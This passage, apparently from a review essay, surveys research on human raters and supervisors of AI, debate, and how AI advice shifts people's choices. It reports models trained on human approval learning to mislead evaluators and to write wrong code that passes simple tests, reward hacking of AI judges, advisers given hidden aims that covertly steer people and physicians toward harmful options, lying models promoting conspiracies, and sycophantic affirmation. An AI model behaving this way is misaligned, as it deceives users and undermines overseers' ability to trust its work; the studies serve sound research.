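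Engel and colleagues would leave such decisions to legislatures and courts, since the law is not supposed to follow every popular view. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft about to be used as a weapon, because human dignity in German constitutional law forbids the state to weigh some lives against others. An AI system advising a German official should presumably follow that ruling even if most Germans would shoot the aircraft down. People who object to a law can at least campaign to change it, but they can't easily do the same with preferences a model learned from unknown raters.

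The law leaves many decisions to individuals, and people don't need to agree on them. An AI assistant can follow one man's wishes about his dinner and his neighbour's wishes about hers. But a self-driving car has to apply one rule to its passengers and to the pedestrians in front of it, whatever each of them would have preferred.

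## People as trainers and supervisors of AI

An AI system learns what people want from the specific people whose job is to train it, regardless of whose wishes developers intend it to follow. Some people choose the texts that a model learns from, or write sample answers for it to imitate. Others compare its answers, and training on human feedback turns their choices into a score that the model learns to increase. Auditors look for faults in the finished model, and someone may have to approve its actions or stop it while it carries out tasks. Voudouris and colleagues argue that researchers have hardly examined how people make these judgements.

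The same human error can do more damage during training than during supervision. An overseer who misses a harmful action lets one action through, but a rater who prefers a confident answer to a correct one helps teach the model to sound confident with every user.

### Five weaknesses

Voudouris and colleagues name five weaknesses in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise.

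Context can change a rating even when the thing rated stays the same. In a survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people scored two pairs of prompts, each pair saying the same thing in different words. The average score moved by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair, and only two participants (about 13%) ever moved by 15 points or more. Better evidence comes from decades of research on other kinds of choice. For example, adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, as Voudouris and colleagues note in their workshop proposal.

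Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, give the example of donated kidneys, where people dispute how much waiting time, age and urgency should count. If an AI system recommends a 25-year-old patient over a 60-year-old who has waited three years longer, one rater may mark the recommendation right and another wrong, and more careful rating would not resolve the disagreement.

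People pay less attention when almost everything they check is fine, and AISI expects this to be the normal situation for people who audit an AI system's actions for rare failures. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and an auditor catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 actions, she will flag nine harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the actions she flags will be harmless. She will probably examine the last of them less carefully than the first.

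To judge a decision, a supervisor has to consider what would have happened otherwise, but people often look at the result instead. BIT asked people to imagine they had driven a passenger to the airport by the Industrial Route, after an app said it made drivers late 11% of the time and the Express Route 15%. Half then learned that the passenger had caught the flight, and half that the passenger had missed it. Among people who had no AI help, those told of a missed flight were 32 percentage points more likely to favour the Express Route for the next trip than those told the passenger had caught it, though the Express Route was still more likely to make them late. A rater who thinks like this will punish an AI agent for bad luck and reward it for a reckless choice that happened to succeed.

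Finally, the supervisor may be unable to judge the work. AISI gives the example of a rater who reads a piece of code and cannot tell whether it will run. She can try running it, but she also has to know which tests would expose a fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same problem for safety research, warning that human approval of such work does not show that it is correct.

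### Giving up money to teach an AI fairness

People can make different choices when they know an AI system will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, showed this in five experiments with the ultimatum game. Participants played the responder, accepting or refusing offers from other people and from an AI system. The researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI proposer. These participants refused more unfair offers than the others, even when they would never play against the AI they were training.

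In a 2023 paper, Treiman and colleagues describe two experiments of this kind. Each participant accepted or refused 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Offers of $3 or less counted as unfair. For people training an AI, the screen also showed a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid the participant 5% of what they had earned in it. Refusing $3 therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or about 0.6 cents on average.

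In the first experiment, the 110 people training an AI refused more unfair offers than the 103 in the control group (p = 0.01), and refused about as many fair ones. But they expected to face their AI in a later session with a larger bonus, so they may have been trying to get better offers for themselves. The second experiment added a group whose AI would only ever face other people. This group refused unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, and both groups refused more of them than the control group (p < 0.001).

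Self-interest therefore seems a poor explanation, though people may have hoped that others would do the same for them. The webcam may also explain the result, because only people training an AI saw it, and a picture of a camera might make anyone behave as if watched. A control group that saw the webcam but heard nothing about training would help to settle this. The researchers also didn't say how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what a refusal would teach it.

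In the 2024 study, participants could return and play again, knowing that their answers would not train an AI. Those who had trained an AI before still refused unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. That may be right, but training may instead have made people decide what they would tolerate. The researchers did not ask about motives, and in WashU's account of the study, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool acknowledges that participants "could just be taking the easy way out".

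*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three follow-up experiments that changed what a selfish person should do. Participants trained an AI *responder*, which would later answer proposals from them or from other participants. Someone training it for her own use could accept $2 now, teach the AI to accept $2, and later offer it $2 and keep $8. Participants refused unfair offers anyway, which counts against a calculated plan to earn more. Treiman and colleagues infer that people relied on intuition more than deliberation, but someone who had deliberated carefully and wanted AI systems to insist on fairness would also have refused.

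### Choices made for training and choices made elsewhere

A responder might accept $3 in an ordinary game but refuse it when she is training an AI. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α measures how much she dislikes getting less than the other player. Her acceptance implies an α below 3/4, while her refusal implies one above it. An AI system that learned from the training session would therefore predict her choices in ordinary games badly.

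Her values needn't have changed between the two games. An ordinary refusal affects her and one proposer, while a refusal during training may improve the offers that many later players get. She could care about other people just as much in both games and still refuse only in the second. Or she may just want to look good to the researchers. Ellis and Huang avoided the problem by not telling people that their final choices would be used to score the AI agents, which made sense because they wanted to predict choices.

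Prediction usually isn't the purpose of training, though. If an AI is going to propose splits to strangers, what she thinks it should offer matters more than what she would accept. The man who buys steak might choose lentils if he knew that a shopping assistant would copy his choice in thousands of households. He would be choosing a rule for other people as well as his own dinner, and that choice may reflect his values better than what he buys for himself.

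Treiman and colleagues found that people stuck to a choice after the reason for it had gone. This gives the view some support, since these people may well endorse the choice, but habit would produce the same behaviour. To tell the two apart, a researcher could show people how much more often they now refuse unfair offers, raise the stakes, and ask whether they want to keep refusing. Raising the stakes matters because people accept more unfair offers when there is more money to lose, as acknowledged in the 2023 paper.

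There are also reasons to prefer choices that people make without an AI in mind. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Even well-meaning people may set an example for an AI and then be unhappy when it follows that example.

### Does human feedback training assume too much?

More broadly, BIT argues that human feedback training relies on too simple a view of preferences. In this view, people's preferences are stable and exist before they meet the AI, what people say matches what they do, and they can rank their priorities consistently. Behavioural research gives reasons to doubt all of these assumptions.

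The assumption of consistency comes from giving each response a single score. If raters prefer A to B 88% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, A's score is 2 points above B's and B's is 2 points above C's, so the model has to predict that they prefer A to C 98% of the time. If raters instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, the best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if raters had no preference between the responses.

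BIT's other points apply less directly to the method. The formula allows for raters who contradict themselves, because it only predicts how often they will pick A. Raters also mostly choose between responses instead of stating their intentions, so the gap between what people say and do is not quite the problem. It seems more serious that raters don't bear the consequences of their choices, since a rater who likes a cheerful investment tip loses no money if the tip is bad.

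Training on people's first reactions also leaves out what happens later. In BIT's example, an assistant trained on people's wish to save money drifts towards looser financial advice because its user responds better to that advice.

BIT suggests that developers tell raters to reward "helpful friction" (answers that make a user stop and think). It also suggests that they build a "digital twin" of each user, a personal reward model based on her feedback, the AI's answers and signals such as how long she pauses over them. Developers would retrain her assistant against this model every week or month, giving her stated long-term goals more weight than her impulses. Some rules for psychological safety would stay fixed, whatever users liked in the moment.

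BIT reports no trial of these changes. In Treiman and colleagues' research, being told about training was apparently enough to change people's choices, which suggests that new instructions would change ratings, but not that they would improve them. The digital twin would also depend on signals that are hard to interpret, since a user who pauses over an answer may be impressed, confused or distracted. Giving the user's long-term goals more weight is partly a moral decision, because someone who says she wants to save and then buys a holiday may not regret it.

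BIT came closest to testing helpful friction in an experiment on AI advice with 3,793 people. One group had to use a chatbot that encouraged reflection instead of giving direct answers. In that group, 65% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use an ordinary chatbot and 94% of those who had no chatbot. The reflective chatbot also did little to stop an arbitrary number from swaying people's estimates. This is weak evidence against friction, since a few minutes with a chatbot can't show whether people would be grateful for the friction after a year. A better test would be to randomly give raters the old or the new instructions, train one model on each set of ratings, and track the savings of people who used each model.

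### Answers that became more convincing

Raters with stable preferences may still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what training on human approval does when raters can't tell. They used questions with known answers so they could compare the answers people approved with the correct ones.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from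 the model before or after the training.

For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on people's judgements of similar arguments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
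| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. When the reward model was based on judgements of arguments, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

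These results reflect the evaluators' attention as much as their expertise. The evaluators had three minutes to judge passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read. The programming result is also partly due to the study's design. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded the model when a program passed its two simplest tests, which is similar to how the students tended to check programs. This training could be expected to produce programs that pass simple tests. Both models were small and are now old. Current models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot.

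### Debate with human judges

If a model can learn to argue well for a wrong answer, a second model might be able to show what is wrong with the argument. Researchers have tested this idea, called debate, with AI debaters and human judges. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, right or wrong, and answers the judge's questions. Short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions in 2022, but a 2023 study found that debate worked better than the single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

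In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

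People with mainstream views ended up 15 points more accurate after debate than after hearing the adviser, but about half of that difference arose because the adviser made them less accurate. For sceptics, debate's advantage was under 5 points and not statistically significant. When a judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge ended with the right answer only 49% of the time.

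The single adviser also left people badly overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after the single adviser, compared with 0.25 for someone who always claimed to be 50% sure.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects less familiar to most people than COVID-19, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Its five experiments involved 507 people in total, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both the debaters and the adviser. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy with the single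 adviser changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain is real but easy to overrate. These judges began below 50%, so someone who dropped a false belief and then guessed would also improve. With about a hundred people per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. In another of the experiments, people who watched a debate and then answered a related question scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance either. Debate seems to have been better at weakening false beliefs than at leading people to correct ones.

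One question in AISI's research agenda is whether pooling raters' answers, weighting them by confidence or letting raters talk would help, and Carro and colleagues give some early answers. When they combined individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Confidence was also informative, as judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the total.

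Voting helps only if the voters are more often right than wrong and don't all make the same mistakes. If three people err independently, their majority is right 65% of the time when each is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. If they all share a misconception, adding more voters who share it doesn't correct the error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate is unlikely to be enough for safety research, partly because debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason.

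All these experiments also needed questions with known answers, so they can't show whether debate would help people with questions that have none, such as who should get a kidney. Rahman's and Carro's teams didn't train the debaters to win over their judges, although training for approval made Wen and colleagues' models so misleading.

Researchers have started to train debaters, but they use AI judges, which are cheaper than people and not always a good substitute for them. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports gains from debate but, according to Carro and colleagues, only where the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

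*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closest to a remedy for what Wen and colleagues found. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to reward. Models trained through debate did less of it than models trained on an AI judge's ratings alone. However, the debaters learned to exploit the judge unless the researchers limited the length of the debaters' arguments. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but they left a critic little room to explain a subtle error. Carro and colleagues held their debaters to 100 words a turn to keep the human judges' attention.

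## How AI advice changes people's choices

Suppose the man who swaps chicken for steak uses a new shopping assistant for a month. By the end he eats lentils most nights and says he is delighted with the assistant. It may have helped him live by his views on animals, or it may have persuaded him to eat lentils because its maker has a deal with a lentil company. He would be delighted in both cases, so his satisfaction doesn't show which one happened.

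If an AI system can change what people approve of, their later approval doesn't by itself show that the system served them well. Suppose a man rates steak dinners 8 out of 10 and lentil dinners 5. One assistant leaves his tastes alone and orders steak. Another changes his tastes until he rates lentils 8 and steak 5, then orders lentils. He rates his dinner 8 in both cases, so a satisfaction survey would score the two assistants equally. But lentils are 3 points worse than steak by his old ratings and 3 points better by his new ones.

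The man's old ratings are not always the right standard either, because people learn. BIT notes that Go players took up completely new moves after playing against an AI system, and presumably few of them want to return to their old way of playing. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* suggests that a recommender system should help users work out what they want to want. The man may well want to want lentils, but an assistant that can change his taste in food can probably also change what he wants to want.

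To detect such changes, researchers have to study people and the AI together and vary what the AI does. They can avoid relying on people's later approval by deciding in advance which choice is worse and counting how often the AI leads people to it. Where neither choice is clearly worse, they can choose at random which one the AI favours.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had fifty specialists in inferring cause and effect from data analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent, then make a policy recommendation. For each of four decisions in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would make the best honest case for. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Most of these decisions would therefore have gone the other way if the agent had favoured the other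 option. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

Afterwards, more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were defensible, so the agent can't be said to have led them into error. But they would probably have felt that the opposite analysis was just as much their own if the agent had argued for it.

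### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

An AI system influences someone if she would have believed, wanted or chosen something else without it. Persuasion and manipulation are two kinds of influence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) defines persuasion as open guidance through logical argument and ethical appeals, and manipulation as covert influence in pursuit of a hidden aim, often by exploiting a person's biases or emotions.

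Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as fracking and the death penalty with a tool that suggested how to finish their sentences. When the suggestions favoured one side, the writers' own opinions shifted towards that side without their noticing. The tool never argued with anyone, but it may still have persuaded people, because a suggested phrase can contain a reason that the writer finds good. An experimenter could test this by giving other people the same reasons as a list. If their opinions shifted less, something other than the reasons influenced the writers, perhaps the experience of having written the words.

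The boundary between persuasion and manipulation is harder to draw. Herdağdelen and colleagues' agent gave honest reasons, but the specialists did not know that a coin flip had determined which side it argued. Under Sabour and colleagues' definitions, the honest reasons point to persuasion and the concealment points to manipulation. Revealing the aim is an imperfect test of which one occurred. Influence that comes from the reasons should survive disclosure, but influence that isn't persuasion can survive it too, since warning people about the biased writing tool did not stop their opinions from shifting.

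In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. People who heard arguments for the theory found the model more informative and collaborative than people who heard arguments against it, and came away trusting AI more. The model argued for conspiracies much less persuasively when the researchers told it to give only accurate information. People may not be able to tell when an AI is manipulating them, so researchers studying manipulation have to check the AI's claims and instructions.

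### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour and colleagues tested how much an AI with a hidden aim could influence people's choices through its advice. They first posted the study in February 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published it in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

Each of the 233 participants worked through three scenarios. Some considered purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop), and others considered emotional problems (low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend and criticism at work). Each scenario described what an imaginary user needed and offered four options. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI adviser for at least ten turns.

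The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three advisers, all running on GPT-4o. The first was neutral and had instructions to benefit the user. The second had a hidden aim and could earn 100 points for persuading the user to choose one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option, and nothing for the best one. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychological research, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

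For purchases, the researchers wrote a budget and a list of requirements into the scenario, then designed one product to fit them and three bad alternatives. The first alternative looked like a scam, with a low price, few or no reviews and availability only by pre-order. The second went over budget and had features the user did not need. The third was cheap at first but required a subscription that eventually pushed the total over budget. For emotional troubles, the researchers judged the options by earlier research on coping. The best option was to take active steps, which that research links to less anxiety and depression, and the bad ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

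The standard for purchases is firmer than the one for quarrels, because it follows from what the imaginary user asked for. In a particular quarrel, keeping away from a friend for a while may be wise even if something else works better on average. But both standards were set before anyone spoke to an adviser, so the adviser could not change them.

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
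|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a bad option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| **Emotional troubles** | | | |
| Switched to a bad option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Called the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

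These figures come from the results section of the 2025 version. Its abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (35.8% with the neutral adviser and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim). The results figures also include people who moved from one bad option to another, so they overstate how many people the advisers talked out of a good choice. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the *PNAS* version reports that a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring a bad option by roughly five to eight.

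Sabour and colleagues conclude that people found the manipulative advisers about as helpful as the neutral one. That is true for emotional troubles when the adviser had only a hidden aim. The share calling it helpful hardly changed, although more than three times as many people switched to a bad option. For purchases, the share fell by 11 points, and by 19 when the adviser also had the tactics. Up to 29% of these participants said unprompted that the adviser seemed to have an ulterior motive. Anyone who could compare the ratings with a neutral adviser's would have had some warning, but a company that saw only that 87% of people called its own adviser helpful would have had little reason to worry.

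Giving the adviser a list of tactics did not clearly increase the number of bad choices. Sabour and colleagues infer that a hidden aim is enough for an adviser to manipulate people, even without expertise. However, the adviser without the list also had each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with them, so it had more than a hidden aim.

The participants were also choosing for an imaginary user and might have been more careful with their own money. Expertise does not seem to protect people, though. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from their own field, the intensive care of brain injury and disease. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions. One told the model to steer them towards options that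 an expert consensus had judged correct, and the other towards options it had judged harmful.

When the model had hostile instructions, the rate of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and the rate of correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly safer. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

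### How a small bias grows

An AI system can also mislead people when nobody has given it a hidden aim. The clearest example is a study BIT describes, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, so anyone who said "more sad" over 50% of the time was biased.

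They then trained an image-recognition program on the 5,000 answers and had it advise a new group. On each of 300 trials, a participant gave her own answer, saw the program's answer and could change hers. The researchers measured bias in the answers she gave before seeing the program's, so she couldn't have simply copied it. For comparison, they ran the same chain with people in place of the program.

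| Share of sets judged "more sad" | AI in the middle | People in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| AI or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New group before any advice | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group while receiving advice | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last figure for the AI chain is an average. The new group began at 50.7% and reached 61.4% in the final block of trials. In the chain of people, the small difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant, and it did not grow.

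The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. People judged only 63% of the sets correctly. If answers don't depend on the faces at all, a program matches the most answers by always giving the more common one. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same share of "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. An AI system that learns from human judgements is therefore most likely to exaggerate a bias where people find the judgement hard.

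The program's advice was more biased than people's, but participants also gave more weight to anything they believed came from an AI. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the program disagreed with them, and 11% of the time when a person did. When Glickman and Sharot passed off the program as a person, the figure was 17%, and when they passed off people as an AI, it was 32%. The label alone accounts for most of the difference in how often participants changed their answers. Even people's advice made participants somewhat more biased over time when it was labelled as coming from an AI, from 49.0% to 54.6%.

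The experiment ran the loop only once. To observe the snowball effect they describe, Glickman and Sharot would have to train a new program on the last group's answers and repeat the process. Real developers can also check a system's answers, which would slow the effect, at least for questions that have a right answer.

In a further experiment, participants estimated what percentage of a set of dots were moving to the right, then saw an algorithm's answer that was about 25 points too high. Their own estimates drifted upward, by about 5 points in the longest version of the experiment. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates. The two algorithms had about equally strong effects, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. Self-reports are therefore a poor measure of how much an AI has influenced people, especially when its influence is bad.

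The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. White men made up 85% of the financial managers in its images. After seeing some of these images, participants more often chose a White man when asked which person in a row of faces was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

One possible remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that this helped trainee teachers. Answering first may not be enough when people use the same system repeatedly. Glickman and Sharot's participants did so on every trial, and their judgements still drifted because each piece of advice affected the next answer. The drift may also last. BIT cites a study in which clinicians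 kept making biased judgements after they stopped using a biased AI model for diagnosis.

### Advice that people want to hear

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear. It poses a different measurement problem because it can harm people without changing what they originally wanted.

Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. They first compared 11 language models with people. According to PsyPost, one set of prompts came from an internet forum where people recount a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used 2,000 posts in which the forum's readers unanimously judged the poster to be in the wrong. Other prompts described forging a supervisor's signature or acting out of spite. Across the tests, the models affirmed users 49%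 more than people did, according to *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*.

The researchers then ran randomised experiments on people. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, sycophantic replies made participants less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with someone else. They also increased participants' trust in the AI, preference for it and dependence on it. Participants rated more sycophantic replies higher, and a single sycophantic reply was enough to have an effect.

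Worse advice made people view the adviser more favourably in this experiment, whereas in Sabour and colleagues' experiment it made them view the adviser somewhat less favourably. A developer who trained a model on users' ratings would make its advice even worse, even if every rater fully understood the reply and answered honestly.

Comparing people's wishes before and after the advice would not expose the problem either. A man who has quarrelled with his sister and wants to hear that he was right gets what he wanted, and is still pleased with it afterwards. The advice partly harms his sister, who doesn't get an apology, but nobody asks her to rate the chatbot. Judging such advice requires an outsider's view, such as that of the forum's readers. Their verdict against an author is more convincing because they heard only the author's side, and someone who loses everyone's sympathy while telling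 their own story was probably in the wrong.

The experiments measured what people were willing to do, but many people who intend to apologise never do. Checking a few weeks later how many participants had apologised would be a better test of whether flattery changes behaviour.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open conversation

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a company could change its users' politics in ordinary use by quietly rewriting its chatbot's instructions, as these experiments might suggest. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states spent a month getting used to it.

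The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of UBI whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The chatbot was to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The other participants used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation in a survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

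The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hints would shift support by 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the conversation would shift it by 21 points.

People could easily tell that the survey chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still influenced them, and secrecy did not make it more persuasive. People who received the hints were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as people who did not.

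Hints had so little effect partly because most conversations never came near the topic. The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the users with secret instructions had heard about it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% never heard a word about UBI. The average effect of the instructions is

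average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected no one else, the effect on those people was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. Reaching everyone would have doubled the average effect, but only to a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

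Much of the rest probably comes from how little the chatbot said. Its sentences that named UBI totalled about 54 words in a typical conversation with hints, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation. Repeating the hints did not seem to make up for this. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

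Forgetting may matter too. Among people whose conversations had included an opportunity to bring up UBI within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. This evidence is only suggestive, because people chose what to talk about and when.

### How much an expert can say

In three of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

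The AI models moved people about 13 points further towards the policy than a chat about a non-political topic did. By the same measure, ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after two four-hour sessions with a tool for studying the AI that had outperformed them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

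The AI lost its lead and only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers made its replies about as short and slow as a debater's. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far people moved, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up.

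The researchers restricted length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A slow reply also gives the other person more time to think of an objection. Still, the result fits Velez and colleagues' experiment well, because a sentence or two about UBI can include only a few facts.

In the fourth experiment, the AI also did better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI gave no more to the charity than the others did.

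### Why the results need not conflict

Velez and colleagues found a small effect of hints and a large effect of conversation in the same experiment, so different participants or topics can't explain the difference. It comes from how often the subject came up, how much the AI said about it, and how soon afterwards the researchers asked. Hackenburg's team and Sabour's had every participant discuss the subject at length and measured the effect within minutes. The hints, by contrast, were rare and short, and many people had days or weeks to forget them.

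The strength of people's views may also affect how easily AI changes them. Sabour's participants had first seen the unbranded products only a few minutes earlier, so their preferences should have been easy to change. But firm views can't be the main reason the hints failed, because the open conversation also changed people's views on UBI a lot, even though they had already been answering questions about it for weeks.

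Repetition may explain why Glickman and Sharot's program influenced people without giving reasons, while Velez's hints about UBI failed. The program's influence grew as it answered the same kind of question 300 times in one sitting, whereas Velez's users heard about UBI two or three times on average in eight weeks. The failure of a few hints is weak evidence about a system that someone consults on the same kind of judgement every day, as a doctor or a recruiter might.

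Velez and colleagues' finding is reassuring about AI slipping politics into conversations on other subjects. Only 0.7% of conversations on their platform were about elections, and a company that wanted more influence would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which users and auditors would notice more easily. The finding is much less reassuring when someone asks an AI which fitness tracker to buy or which drug to give a patient, because that person has raised the subject, wants a full answer and will probably act on it the same day.

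## Delegating decisions to AI

Someone who takes an AI's advice about a fitness tracker still buys the tracker herself, and can change her mind before paying. If she delegates the purchase, the AI chooses the tracker and pays for it. Economists call the person who hands over a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent, and they have long studied how such arrangements go wrong.

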